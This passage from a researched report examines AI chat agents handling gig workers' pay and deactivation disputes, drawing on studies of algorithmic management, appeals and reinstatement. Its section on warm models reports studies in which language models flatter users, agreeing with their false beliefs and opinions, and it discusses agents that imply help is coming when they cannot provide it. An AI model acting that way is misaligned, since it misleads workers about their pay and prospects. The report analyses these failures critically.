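So the same kind words, attached to the same favourable decision, earned less trust when they came from a machine. This need not contradict the high ratings for AI sympathy, because the two lines of research measured different things. A reader can find a message well written and caring without trusting the manager who sent it. The HKUST studies dealt with approved requests, and the gap might be larger or smaller for refusals. *How Perceived Lack of Benevolence Harms Trust of Algorithmic Management* (Li and Bitterly, 2022), an early version of the research, found that people in abusive workplaces distrusted human and algorithmic managers equally, so replacing the agent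 with a person might not earn much trust on a platform that treats its drivers badly.

Losing an account probably resembles the accident more than the holiday request. It is sudden and frightening, and the driver may want someone who can grasp what it means. Li and Bitterly advise companies to leave such moments to people and use AI for routine work such as rosters. They also found that riders trusted the combined system more when managers visibly stepped in, for instance when the software had wrongly penalised someone. In *AI Decision Making with Dignity?*, Bankins, Formosa and colleagues (2022) compared human and AI decisions across six areas of personnel management, and people there also generally felt more respectfully treated when a human decided.

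Putting a person's name on text that a model wrote may not solve the problem. PsyPost's *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere* describes a workplace study in which readers judged managers who did this as less caring. A support worker who sends the agent's condolences under their own name risks the same judgment if the driver suspects that a model wrote them.

### Does a warmer model get more wrong?

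The warm messages discussed so far add sentences and leave the facts unchanged. With a language model, changing the tone can also change the facts it states, as Ibrahim and colleagues first reported in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025; final version in *Nature*, April 2026).

The researchers started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite each reply with more empathy, reassurance and informal language, and told it to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies, from a small open one to GPT-4o itself, and compared each with its original version on questions with known answers about trivia, popular misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

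The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. Warm training raised the error rate on plain questions by 7.4 percentage points on average, less than the 10 to 30 points reported in the abstract. The gap was 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness, and 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that the capital of France is London.

Training of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the five models on the same conversations in a cold, terse style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 lower. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, also caused errors, but fewer and less consistently.

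Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the experiment lacked a control in which the replies kept their original tone. They collected about ten times as many conversations of the same kind and trained three small models on them with the replies unchanged, and these models got worse too. One model's maths score fell from 0.82 to 0.55 after neutral training and to 0.59 after warm training. Shi and colleagues conclude that much of the harm came from training on casual chats that look nothing like the test questions. When they used examples closer to the test questions, warm training did little damage on most tests.

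One result in their own data still counts against warmth. They tested whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as true. Even with the better-matched examples, honesty scores fell in all three models after warm training, in one case from 0.50 to 0.27. Models trained to match their tone to the subject scored higher than the warm ones each time.

The two studies aren't fully consistent. If training on casual chat were the whole problem, the cold models should have deteriorated as well. But a terse style may suit factual questions, and Shi and colleagues trained only small models. The evidence suggests that developers can make a model warmer without making it much less accurate, but they shouldn't assume that a warmer model has kept its accuracy. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) recommends testing any persona change together with accuracy in the field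 where the model will work.

For a platform, that field is pay rules and deactivation policy, which neither study tested. An agent that answers from help articles and has a guardrail like DoorDash's might avoid many of the extra errors. If it didn't, and it normally got 100 of every 1,000 pay questions wrong, an extra 7.4 percentage points would raise that to 174. For drivers who sound sad, an extra 11.9 points would raise it to 219.

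A chat agent's tendency to agree with users could hurt workers. A courier who writes, "I'm sure the bonus covers cancelled orders," may get a friendly yes and work a weekend for a bonus that is never paid. A driver who writes, "I suppose I must have done something wrong," may get the same reply and give up a good appeal. The second mistake is harder to notice because the driver has no reason to come back.

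When a user expresses distress, a chat agent can also fail to answer the question. When Shi and colleagues added emotional phrases to medical questions, one small model's accuracy fell from 0.43 to 0.29, and it sometimes directed people to crisis services instead of answering. A driver who writes that they're desperate and asks where their £200 has gone still needs an answer to that question.

The simplest remedy is to instruct the agent to be warm about feelings and direct about facts. When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini this instruction, it got its best trivia score, whereas a blanket instruction to be warm lowered its score from 0.73 to 0.62. But on a separate test, the model still usually agreed with users' opinions under every instruction they tried, so a prompt alone won't stop an agent from telling workers what they want to hear.

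### Is the sympathy deceptive?

Some critics hold that a machine's sympathy is dishonest even when the rest of the message is accurate. As Wenger and colleagues summarise the argument, a model has no feelings to share and no wish to ease anyone's suffering, so its empathy is fake and arguably deceptive. Others reply that what matters is whether the person feels comforted or understood.

A driver with a blocked account who knows that the agent is a program is unlikely to believe that it worries about them. They may well believe that its concern means something will happen next, and this is probably the bigger problem. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) proposes that human empathy tells people what to expect, because someone who shows concern today is more likely to stand by them later. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* adds that people value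 empathy partly for the time and attention it takes, and a chatbot gives up nothing by expressing concern.

An agent that writes, "I know how important this is, and I want to get it sorted for you," suggests that help is coming but doesn't commit anyone to providing it. If the agent can't open a case or reach anyone who can, it has misled the driver about their prospects. Even a driver who knows it is a machine can be misled, since machines do restore accounts. The driver may wait for help that isn't coming while the 30 days run out.

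The best reply to the charge that warm messages are deceptive is that companies owe workers courtesy in any case. A call-centre worker who reads "I'm sorry to hear that" from a script may feel nothing and have no power over the account, yet few people would call that worker a liar. Doubts about whether software can be sincere don't justify rudeness to someone who has just lost their income. A cold notice can also deceive, for example if it includes the sentence "This decision follows a full review" when nobody looked at the case.

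I think this reply justifies courtesy, but courtesy requires fairly little. Plain language, a prompt answer and an acknowledgement that losing access is serious would cover most of it, and none of these implies that the agent cares or can help. The reply doesn't justify "I'll do everything I can" from an agent that can do nothing. That agent could just as politely write, "I can't change this decision or see the reasons for it. A reviewer can do both, and this button sends them your case."

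## What field studies of platform workers say about dealing with automated managers

Uber drivers complained about robotic support years before the company had a language model to answer them. For *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (2016), Rosenblat and Stark followed five online driver forums from December 2014 to September 2015, gathered about 1,350 posts, emails and other items, and interviewed seven drivers at length. They acknowledge that people who post on forums may have stronger opinions than other drivers, but the emails drivers shared there show what support looked like.

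### Template replies and "Uber's robots"

When Rosenblat and Stark studied Uber's drivers, the company dealt with them almost entirely by email and text. Drivers wrote to community support representatives, some in the Philippines and some employed by American staffing agencies, and usually got a template reply. Drivers whose questions didn't match a template had to keep writing. Drivers called the representatives "Uber's robots". Some believed that software chose the first reply by looking for keywords, so they typed "escalate to manager" into their messages, hoping to reach a supervisor sooner. Rosenblat and Stark don't establish whether they were right about the software.

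The replies could be polite, and Rosenblat reports in *The Future of Work* that they often arrived quickly. One typical reply went to drivers who wanted payment for returning things that passengers had left in the car. It began, "I understand that it does take you time to return items", then explained that Uber pays only for trips requested through the app. The reply restates and acknowledges the driver's complaint before refusing it, much like the empathic messages that Gueorguieva and colleagues collected from language models. It does at least state the rule, so the driver knows not to expect any money.

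Other replies did not answer the question. Jason, a driver in Raleigh, North Carolina, emailed Uber to ask why its share of the fare had risen from 20% to 28% on one type of ride when it was doing nothing extra for the money. Uber answered that he would earn more. Another driver asked why Uber had promised the biggest night of the year when "everything is dead". The representative gave a general explanation that could apply to any night: Uber predicts demand from previous years and can't always be right.

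Larry, who drove near Austin, got further. Uber cut his pay for a trip roughly in half because the passenger claimed he had taken an inefficient route. He sent dashcam footage of the passenger directing him turn by turn, and Uber gave the money back. Larry knew what the passenger had alleged, had his own recording, and got it to a person or system that could restore the fare. A driver missing any one of these would probably have lost the money, even if Uber's email was kind.

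Rosenblat later rode more than 5,000 miles with drivers for a book, *Uberland* (2018). *Inside the Gig Economy*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, reports that her research covered 125 interviews and 400 rides in 25 American and Canadian cities, along with forums that had nearly 300,000 members. According to a getAbstract summary, drivers had only 48 hours to claim a missing cancellation fee, and many didn't try to recover lost pay because Uber made it so difficult.

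### The "faceless boss"

By 2017, Janelle Sallenave, the Uber manager in charge of improving how the company handled drivers' and riders' problems, was describing its support much as drivers did. In NPR's *To Keep Drivers From Leaving, Uber Tries To Treat Them Better*, she accepted the label "faceless boss", the title of a radio series about drivers who couldn't reach anyone at the company. She recalled that in the early days a driver might have the mobile number of the city's general manager. Then Uber centralised its operations to grow faster, and support became "something that almost feels like a chatbot". Drivers had to sort out problems by text message, which took six exchanges on average.

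Uber announced several changes, including a hotline for drivers, who until then had no number to call, even about a crash or a violent passenger. It dropped a rule that removed any driver with three complaints, whether the driver had completed 10 rides or 10,000. Software would still decide which drivers to remove, but with a more complex formula that considered the driver's record and who was complaining. Uber also planned to copy an appeals panel it had tried in Seattle.

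The hotline changed how Uber communicated decisions to drivers, the new formula changed how it made them, and the panel changed how it reviewed them. Only the hotline made the company less faceless, and a driver who got through might still have been talking to someone who couldn't overrule the formula. Dawn Gearhart of the Teamsters, a union that was trying to organise drivers in Seattle, thought Uber was making small concessions to "maintain the balance of power".

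Sallenave meant "chatbot" as a criticism, but people were answering those messages. They sounded like machines because Uber gave them templates and no authority. Replacing them with a language model would make the replies sound more human, but it would not bring back the general manager's phone number.

The templates remained in use. Uber's *Unifying Support Content to Enable More Empathetic and Personalized Customer Support Experiences* describes a system that the company's engineers decided to build in early 2020. It stores the support material that thousands of staff use, including canned responses called "saved replies".

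### Complaints that cost more to read than they are worth

Some platforms don't promise workers a reply. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, companies known as requesters pay people small sums for short online tasks, such as labelling an image or transcribing a snippet of audio. *Turkopticon* (Irani and Silberman, 2013) draws on four years of work with people who do these tasks, a survey of 67 of them, and interviews with four requesters. A requester can reject finished work and keep it without paying. Each rejection also lowers the worker's approval rating, and a low rating disqualifies them from some tasks. The worker can message the requester, but Amazon doesn't require an answer. According to *IG Metall talk*, notes for a talk about the same project, requesters don't even have to read the message.

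Requesters said that answering workers' complaints cost too much. Several pointed out that they each had about a thousand workers. Dahn Tamir, who bought work on a large scale, said the time taken to look at an email "costs more than what you paid them". If a task pays 10 cents and an employee earning $18 an hour spends two minutes on the complaint, the reply costs 60 cents, six times the sum in dispute.

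Rick, the head of a crowdsourcing start-up, told Irani that he used workers' complaints to measure how well his software was judging their work. If one method of checking answers drew many complaints, his team would consider changing it, but the team rarely altered past decisions. A worker who complained might therefore help later workers get paid without getting any money back.

A language model can read and answer a message far more cheaply than an employee can, which weakens the requesters' excuse. But a company could use a chat agent the way Rick used his inbox. The help articles that DoorDash creates from failed chats similarly benefit later couriers, but whether the original courier's pay gets corrected depends on the staff who take over the chat.

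Workers in the survey seem to have cared more about pay than about getting a response. When Irani and Silberman asked what belonged in a workers' bill of rights, 35 of the 67 complained of unfair or arbitrary rejections and 26 wanted faster payment. Only 8 mentioned the lack of response from requesters and Amazon. The question was open-ended, so these figures reflect what people thought to mention. The researchers also admit that they began the project "biased – decidedly so" against this kind of work.

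The researchers responded by building Turkopticon, a browser extension that lets workers review requesters and warn each other. Workers had installed it more than 7,000 times by 2013. It couldn't reverse a rejection, but workers could use it to learn which requesters to avoid. In *Turkopticon: From Software to Worker Organizing*, Irani describes how the project later became a worker-led campaign.

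### Workers who can't find out why

On other platforms, workers get a result they have no way to understand. Rahman (2021), in *The Invisible Cage*, studied a platform for skilled freelancers through more than three years of interviews, documents and observation as a registered user. To distinguish between freelancers more meaningfully, the platform scored them with an algorithm whose criteria it kept hidden. Freelancers felt that the score controlled their work, but they couldn't adjust to it because they couldn't tell what it rewarded. Some experimented with ways to raise it and others limited their activity on the platform, depending partly on how much they relied on the platform and whether their score had fallen.

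Platforms have a reason to keep their formulas secret, since workers who know a formula can game it. Rosenblat and Stark found Uber drivers doing this with surge pricing, the temporary rise in fares when demand is high, and Uber warned one driver that cancelling trips to wait for a surge could lead to deactivation. But a company can explain one result without publishing the formula. It could tell a freelancer that their score fell because two clients reported missed deadlines in March, without saying how much each report counted. The freelancer could then check whether they had missed those deadlines.

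Having a manager in the building doesn't guarantee an explanation either. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) is a two-year study of Amazon warehouse workers in the United States. Cheon read posts in three of their online communities and interviewed 16 workers from 16 warehouses. Scanners, cameras and workstations track how many items each person handles per hour, and a worker who falls behind the target can lose the job. Amazon didn't tell everyone this at the start. One worker found out in the first week, when managers mentioned the worker's package count, and searched online for an explanation instead of asking them.

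Another warehouse worker assumed that the computer recorded everything until she moved to a job carrying empty containers and noticed that managers had stopped scanning her badge. She asked her manager, who told her frankly that managers entered that work by hand. A woman who trained new staff had learned to enter a code herself, because the system would otherwise have shown her as doing nothing.

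When a company gives no reason for a decision, workers often supply their own. Some Indian gig workers, for example, suspected the software of keeping them from their bonuses. The People Space's *When the boss is an app* describes an American driver who felt, after 18 months, that the algorithm was out to get him, while others thought it rewarded their loyalty. The article summarises a 2025 paper by Sherman, Rousseau and colleagues, who argue from earlier studies that gig workers treat algorithms as if they had intentions. They collected no new data and didn't examine support chats. If they are right, an agent that writes "I" and expresses regret would make it even easier for workers to imagine someone behind the decision.

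### Evidence sent to people who can't act on it

Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) has more recent accounts from the United States, based on interviews with 95 platform workers between 2021 and 2023 and a survey of 127 in Texas. The organisation found that workers who dispute a deactivation generally have to write through the app or email call-centre staff, who have little authority to reverse the decision. About 40 of the surveyed workers had lost access at least once, and nearly half of those said the company later cleared them. A third said they received no explanation, and over a third couldn't work out how to appeal.

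Lucy M., who delivered for Favor, a Texas company, lost her account in November 2020 after Favor alleged that she hadn't completed a delivery. She sent photos and location data to show that she had. Favor restored the account a week later, but by then she had lost a week's income and fallen behind on her rent.

Sandra C., a courier for the grocery service Shipt in Austin, received an email saying that more than 10% of her deliveries were late and that she had to take an online course. Her screenshots showed one late delivery out of more than 60 that month, or under 2%. She decided taking the course would be easier than appealing. Five days after she finished it, Shipt deactivated her for not taking it, and she had to repeat it twice before she got her account back. She felt "angry and unheard" and estimated she had lost hundreds of dollars.

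Sandra C. completed the course that the first message asked her to take, even though she could show that the message was wrong. To the company, she would have appeared to accept the late-delivery warning. As a result, when the second error came, she had to prove that she had completed a course she should never have needed.

Juan D., an Amazon Flex driver in Houston, left an hour late because the warehouse was running behind, and couldn't get into one address. Amazon lowered his standing to "At-Risk", the level that can lead to deactivation. "I sent emails explaining the whole thing, but they don't care," he told Human Rights Watch. Amazon wrote to the organisation that it doesn't use automated technology to terminate Flex drivers and that a human is always involved. Juan D.'s complaint was about an earlier stage, when his rating fell and his emails didn't change it. In Li and Bitterly's survey,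 Chinese riders whose human managers could step in against automatic penalties trusted their management more.

### Why many workers go along with it

*The Making of the "Good Bad" Job* (Cameron, 2024), a seven-year study of ride-hailing, offers an explanation for why so many drivers report liking the job if dealing with an automated manager is so frustrating. Knowledge at Wharton's *How workers create meaning in the gig economy* reports that Lindsey Cameron drove part-time for Uber for three years and interviewed 63 drivers over five years for a related study.

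Cameron argues that the app splits the work into tiny steps, each of which involves a choice. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, she listed choices such as whether to accept a ride, which route to take, whether to talk to the passenger and whether to leave a rating. Because each step is so small, the company can manage it by algorithm, but the driver still makes dozens of decisions a day and has a "small but very real amount of choice".

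Drivers use these choices in two ways. Some follow the app's nudges, for example by moving to an area where it shows high demand. Others try to manipulate the system, for example by declining several rides in a row to push up the surge price. Cameron calls these engagement and deviance tactics, and finds that both make drivers feel skilled and keep them working enthusiastically in the company's interest. Drivers who try to beat the app also stay online, which is one of the company's main aims.

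The idea that workers turn quotas into a game comes from Michael Burawoy, a sociologist who saw his colleagues do this when he worked in a factory. As Cheon and Erickson summarise it, neither pay nor pressure fully explained the workers' effort. Beating the quota relieved their boredom and raised output. The warehouse workers Cheon and Erickson studied had their own "tricks" for dealing with the tracking system, and most of these kept productivity high.

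A support chat also offers a series of small choices. The courier who settled for half of the missing £8 chose freely at every step, but no step led to a person who could approve the full amount. Even typing "escalate to manager" looks like a deviance tactic, a small trick that makes the sender feel competent whether or not it works. This extends Cameron's argument, since she didn't study support chats. If it holds, a chat could leave a worker feeling in control even if the agent isn't especially kind.

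Some workers don't experience the choices as real. Sharp's *The human price of dynamic pay* collects the accounts of 11 British workers for the TUC, the federation of British trade unions. One Uber driver has about six seconds to accept each job and fears that the app will withhold work if he rejects too many. He describes the countdown as cognitive pressure disguised as choice. The TUC campaigns against this kind of pay and chose whom to quote, but a driver who has to earn a set sum by the evening has fewer real options than one who drives for extra cash. The appendices to *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management* include a related objection, that Cameron's argument assumes the deviance tactics are equally open to all drivers.

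Cameron writes that consent can mask deeper problems with the work, and in *Remanufacturing Consent* she describes it as more fragile than earlier theories suggested. She also told the Mack Institute, a research centre at her university, that companies need "a human in the loop" and an appeals process.

### What workers lack and what a chat agent could supply

The workers in these studies describe four things they couldn't get: a specific reason, a person with authority, a quick response, and recognition of their side of the story. Human Rights Watch finished its interviews in 2023, and Cheon collected the warehouse workers' posts between 2020 and 2022. These workers mostly dealt with template messages, call centres and managers, so the last two columns of the table are inferences about how a chat agent would change things.

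| What workers lack | A case from the fieldwork | What a chat agent could supply | What it could only imitate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific reason | Freelancers can't tell what moves their score | The actual reason, if the company lets it read the record and pass it on | A fluent account of how scores work in general |
| A person with authority | Drivers type "escalate to manager" | A transfer to that person, or the power to correct some errors itself | A promise to look into it |
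| Speed | Favor takes a week to restore an account | An immediate check of photos and location data | An instant reply about a case that nobody has opened |
| Recognition | A courier feels "unheard" | A note of the worker's account that later decisions take into consideration | "I understand how frustrating this must be" |

The strongest case for chat agents is that they can give reasons. A new warehouse worker who wonders how managers know the packing rate could ask at any hour, in any major language, without worrying about looking suspicious to a supervisor. The company already has this information and only has to decide to share it. When a company wants to keep the reason secret, as Rahman's platform did with its scoring criteria, the agent can explain no more than a template could. It may even do more harm, because workers could recognise Uber's old templates as evasive, whereas a language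 model can write a different, relevant-sounding answer every time.

It is harder to settle whether workers need a person or only an agent with the power to change decisions. If Lucy M.'s photos and location data were as clear as she thought, her case didn't require human judgement, and an agent with permission to restore accounts could have restored hers within minutes. Some drivers also distrust individual bosses. One told Rosenblat that being rated by 100 passengers was better than having a manager "who maybe doesn't like you because he hates your hair". But when a passenger says a driver was drunk and the driver denies it, the platform may have to decide whom to believe, and the driver has good reason to want a person who can be questioned about the decision afterwards. An agent can help by quickly passing the case and its evidence to that person.

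Fast replies do not always resolve a problem quickly. Uber's representatives answered quickly in 2015, but drivers still had to write several times. Lucy M. needed her account back, and a friendly answer in ten seconds would have helped her little if the review had still taken a week.

Much of what these workers wanted recognised was factual, and software could recognise that, though it probably can't provide recognition in the fullest sense. Isabel H., a Shipt shopper in Houston, got a one-star rating because the store had run out of many of the items the customer wanted. The app then gave her less work, and she needed two weeks to recover. An agent could ask what happened, check the store's stock and take the rating out of her average. Unlike a sympathetic message that left the rating in place, this would recognise her side of the story in a way that affected her pay. The woman who trained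 warehouse staff had already found a crude way to give her side when she entered a code to explain why her scanner was idle.

### Whose experience the studies miss

Most of these studies are American, and many of their participants came through forums or campaign groups. Human Rights Watch found many of its interviewees through two organisations of gig workers, and 1,028 people opened its survey, but only 127 remained after checks and the removal of incomplete answers. All 16 warehouse workers in Cheon's study came from online communities, and 13 were in their twenties. Many others refused to talk to her because they had signed a non-disclosure agreement, had no energy left after work or didn't believe that she was independent of Amazon. Rosenblat met drivers for *Uberland* as a paying passenger who could rate them, which may have affected what they told her, according to Allegra Lab's review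 of the book.

Findings from American drivers may not carry over to other countries. In Indian cities, driving, delivery and domestic work were informal jobs, divided by caste, religion, class and gender, long before the apps arrived. A woman who finds cleaning jobs through an app in Delhi might prefer an automated manager to an employer who treats her badly in person. Workers who struggle to read, or who use the app in a second language, are less likely to post on a forum or fill in a 48-question survey, although a patient chat agent may help them most.

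The most serious gap in the field studies is workers who don't know they have lost anything. If a driver gets a polite but wrong explanation of a low fare and believes it, the driver has no reason to complain on a forum or contact a campaign group. That driver also wouldn't appear among the deactivated workers in a survey. To find such people, researchers would need the company's records or the workers' own data.

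## What an appeal is and why wrong decisions often go unchallenged

Contestability is how far the people affected by a decision can understand it, challenge it and have it corrected. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) limits the term to a person's ability to change a past decision. Alfrink and colleagues (2023) use a wider definition, in which people can call on a human to intervene as part of a continuing relationship with whoever runs the system. Both definitions cover a driver's challenge to Wednesday's £11 fare, but only the wider one covers a challenge to whether Uber should set fares this way at all.

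*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes contestability from recourse. Both are ways to try to reverse a decision, but a person who seeks recourse accepts that the decision was correct, while a person who contests it thinks it was wrong. A driver who loses access because the car's inspection has lapsed can seek recourse by getting a new inspection and then return to work. If the inspection was valid and the software misread the certificate, the driver has to contest the decision.

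An error can also come from outside the model that made the decision. In the Leeds example, the software correctly detected two phones online under one account, and its only mistake was treating this as account sharing. The login record would help that driver much more than an explanation of how a fraud model weighs its inputs.

### Asking, complaining, appealing, reviewing, suing

In an appeal, a worker asks the company to change a particular decision, as when a courier writes "Please release the £8 you withheld on Tuesday." If the courier writes "Why is my third payment missing?", that is a question, which the company can answer fully without changing anything. "Your app keeps losing my money" is a complaint, which the company might close with an apology.

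Human review is carried out by the company, which can have a person review a decision even when nobody has appealed. It can also let software reject an appeal that no person has read. A lawsuit takes the dispute to a court, and arbitration takes it to a private decision-maker. Both can produce decisions that bind the company.

Workers don't necessarily distinguish between a question and an appeal, but how the company labels a message affects what happens next. An appeal usually has a deadline, a file and a recorded result. If a chat agent treats an appeal as a question, the company's statistics will show neither an appeal nor an error.

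A formal appeal process may still give workers no real chance to challenge a decision. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) uses the term "contestation failure" for any structural barrier to a meaningful challenge and describes five kinds. Three of them are opacity, where the person gets no reason; explanations without the evidence behind them; and appeals with no clear criteria for success, which leave reviewers free to decide as they like.

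Capital & Main's *Rideshare Drivers Demand End to 'Firing by App'* reports that Uber deactivated the account of Bernard Moses, a driver in Illinois, in May 2024. When he went to Uber's Chicago office to find out why, a representative told him that a customer had "felt uncomfortable" with him. Moses suspected racial bias, but he couldn't send dashcam footage to contest the complaint because nobody had identified the trip. Uber confirmed that it had reviewed his case and said it had contacted him by phone and in the app.

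Uber limits what it tells drivers about complaints to avoid revealing which rider complained, but tries to give them enough information to respond, a spokesperson told Wishnia in *NYC App-Based Drivers*. In June 2025, Uber announced that it had begun showing drivers a banner in the app for seven days after a complaint. A typical notice might list a rider's report of "inappropriate personal questions" on April 25. With the date, a driver can at least look for that day's recordings.

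### Naming, blaming and claiming

Many workers with a good case never reach an appeal process. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) describes three stages that lead to a dispute. Naming is recognising an experience as an injury, blaming is holding someone else responsible for it, and claiming is asking that party for a remedy. If the other side refuses, there is a dispute. People can drop out at any stage, so a court or an appeals department deals only with those who got through all three.

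A pay shortfall can be hard to recognize. According to BK Reader, a Brooklyn news site, New York City found that Uber Eats had failed to pay couriers the city's minimum rate for time spent on cancelled trips between December 2023 and September 2024. To notice the shortfall, a courier had to know that the minimum covered those trips, keep track of the minutes and check them against the pay. A courier who did notice might still have blamed the customer who cancelled.

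Lost tips are even harder to see. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP Report Shows Uber and DoorDash Drove $550 Million in Delivery Worker Pay Losses* compares average tips of $0.76 per delivery on Uber Eats and DoorDash with $2.17 on restaurant delivery apps that let customers tip at checkout. The department blames "design tricks" for the difference, though the apps' customers may also differ in other ways. A courier can't tell when a customer would have tipped if prompted.

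A worker whose hours are cut might not be able to identify a decision to appeal. A shop worker whose hours fall from 30 to 22 will notice, but may blame a quiet season. If the worker does suspect the scheduling software or the manager, the person to ask is often the one who approves next week's roster. A ride-hailing driver who gets fewer trip offers has no roster to compare with last month's.

At an event announcing nearly $2 million in restitution, the City of New York (2026) said that one worker's complaint under its scheduling laws had led to payments for more than 800 people. Commissioner Levine, whose agency enforces these laws, said that most people assume the city can spot violations itself, but it needs workers to file complaints. Some of the other workers may not have known that their employer was breaking the law, while others may have known and kept quiet.

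Drivers notice a deactivation at once, but they may not know whom to blame. *Fired by An App* (2023), a survey of 810 current and former California drivers by Rideshare Drivers United and a legal organisation, found that two-thirds had lost access at some point. Of those, 30% got no explanation and 42% were told that customers had complained. Drivers told of a complaint may be angry with the passenger and give little thought to how the company checked it.

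Nathaniel Hudson-Hartman, an organiser with Drivers Union Oregon, told Walk-Morris that having to appeal through an app is a particular problem for drivers who have to argue in a second language. Fear may also keep drivers from disputing a wrong fare. Tia Koonse of the UCLA Labor Center told Walk-Morris that removing a single driver could be enough to stop others from organising.

A chat agent can affect all three stages. If a driver notices a shortfall and the agent replies that fares fall when demand is low, the driver may decide that nobody is to blame. The agent could also help a driver notice a shortfall, for example by showing the two fares side by side with the reason for each.

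### Why few people pursue four dollars

An appeal is financially worthwhile only if the amount at stake, multiplied by the chance of winning, exceeds the value of the time it takes. Suppose a courier who can earn $20 an hour is missing $4, and an appeal takes 20 minutes. That time is worth $6.67, so the courier loses $2.67 even if the appeal succeeds.

Appealing is more worthwhile when the loss is larger. If $65 is missing and the appeal takes an hour, the courier needs about a 31% chance of success to break even. A driver who normally makes $100 a day loses $10,000 over a 100-day lockout. Spending three eight-hour days on the case would cost $480 in time, so an appeal would be worth trying with only a 5% chance of success. People don't usually do this calculation, and some will fight over $4 on principle. Still, it fits with a New York survey reported by Khafagy (2025) in *New Report Reveals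 Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices*, which found that nearly all the deactivated drivers surveyed had tried to appeal.

In the Uber Eats case, the company agreed to pay $3.15 million to more than 48,000 workers, or about $65 each, for a period of roughly 40 weeks. Some couriers lost much more, but the average is around $1.60 a week, and few people would file a weekly appeal over that amount.

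If a software fault underpays 48,000 couriers by $4 each, the company keeps $192,000. If 1% of them appeal and all win, it pays back $1,920. The fault may be accidental, but appeals alone give the company little financial reason to find it. A low number of appeals about small sums is therefore very weak evidence that the company's pay is accurate.

A courier who appeals also bears the whole burden, while any correction to the software benefits everyone. Regulators and unions can solve this problem by combining thousands of small losses into one case.

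### What makes a review seem fair

Experiments on contestability have mostly measured what people think of a review process, not whether it corrects mistakes. In *What's the Appeal?*, Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues (2022) asked people to choose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision that differed in who did the review, how it was conducted and how long it took. Researchers use this method, called choice-based conjoint analysis, to work out from many such choices how much each feature matters. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result.

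In a survey for the same study, people also rated human review with participation as the fairest process. Their reasons included dignity, the hope that someone would fully understand their situation, and a better chance of winning. Ratings of fairness may therefore partly reflect which process people expect to favour them.

*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a more discouraging result from an online experiment. Participants faced an unfavourable decision by a social media platform's automated moderation. Some could appeal in one of several ways, and others could not. Compared with having no appeal, none of the appeal designs made participants see the decision as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control.

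The written appeals suggest one reason. Many people contested the particular decision but also objected to automation, inconsistent enforcement and the aims of moderation itself. A reviewer who can only decide whether one post broke one rule can't deal with those objections. Drivers may raise similar ones, such as "A machine shouldn't be able to sack me." That is a serious complaint, but a reviewer who is checking a selfie can't act on it.

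In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) asked 267 people to judge a loan decision and varied whether it came with an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest it. Explanations improved people's view of how well they had been informed, and a way to contest the decision improved their view of the procedure. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight affected either.

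That seems to contradict the preference for human reviewers in the study by Lyons and colleagues, but participants in the two studies answered different questions. People may care little whether someone supervises a lending system in general but a great deal about who reads their own appeal. The finding that contestability helped also seems to conflict with Vaccaro's result, possibly because loan applicants expect a bank to follow a procedure, whereas social media users may have given up expecting one.

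None of these participants had lost a week's income to the decision they were judging. *FareShare* provides evidence about people who had, from organisers at Drivers Union in Washington State. The organisers said that drivers valued "feeling heard, understood, and respected", and they counted it as a success when a driver whose deactivation was justified finally understood the reason. Both points support the idea that a review can help someone whose appeal fails, provided it gives them an answer.

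### Reinstatement rates from 2% to 90%

Published figures on how many American drivers regain their accounts differ enormously, largely because they count different people.

| Place | Share who got back | Who is counted |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 3.5% | More than 30,000 drivers removed from platforms between January 2019 and July 2026, whether or not they appealed |
| New York, survey | 5% at Uber, 2% at Lyft | 154 and 86 survey respondents who had appealed |
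| New York, Independent Drivers Guild | 90% | All the cases the guild opened in 2024, by its own count |
| Seattle | About 80% | Drivers who got help from a union-run resolution centre between July 2021 and January 2023 |

Walk-Morris's Chicago figure is the least useful for judging appeals, because it also counts drivers the companies had good reason to remove. Uber and Lyft both told her that their processes are fair and that drivers can deal with human staff. Lyft said it phones drivers during an investigation and emails those it can't reach.

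The New York survey has the opposite problem, because drivers who had already regained their accounts had less reason to answer. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which represents taxi and app drivers, collected the 341 responses from deactivated drivers, and the Asian American Legal Defense and Education Fund analysed them. The alliance was also campaigning for a city bill against unfair deactivations. Even so, the respondents weren't obviously bad drivers. Wishnia reports that 74% of those on Uber had ratings of at least 4.8 out of 5 when they lost access.

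Lyft told Khafagy that the survey "isn't grounded in reality" and didn't represent its drivers. Uber replied that it had permanently deactivated fewer than 2% of its New York drivers in the first half of 2025, mostly over fraud and safety. That figure shows how common permanent deactivations were, but not how many were mistakes.

The Independent Drivers Guild, which Uber partly funds, suggested that the survey's organisers had been victims of fraud. It claimed more than 4,000 reinstatements in 2024, or 90% of its cases. Uber told Wishnia that it couldn't confirm the number, which might include drivers deactivated more than a year earlier. A guild spokesperson said many "permanent" deactivations result from late vehicle inspections or missing paperwork and end once the driver fixes the problem. False accusations by riders are harder to overturn.

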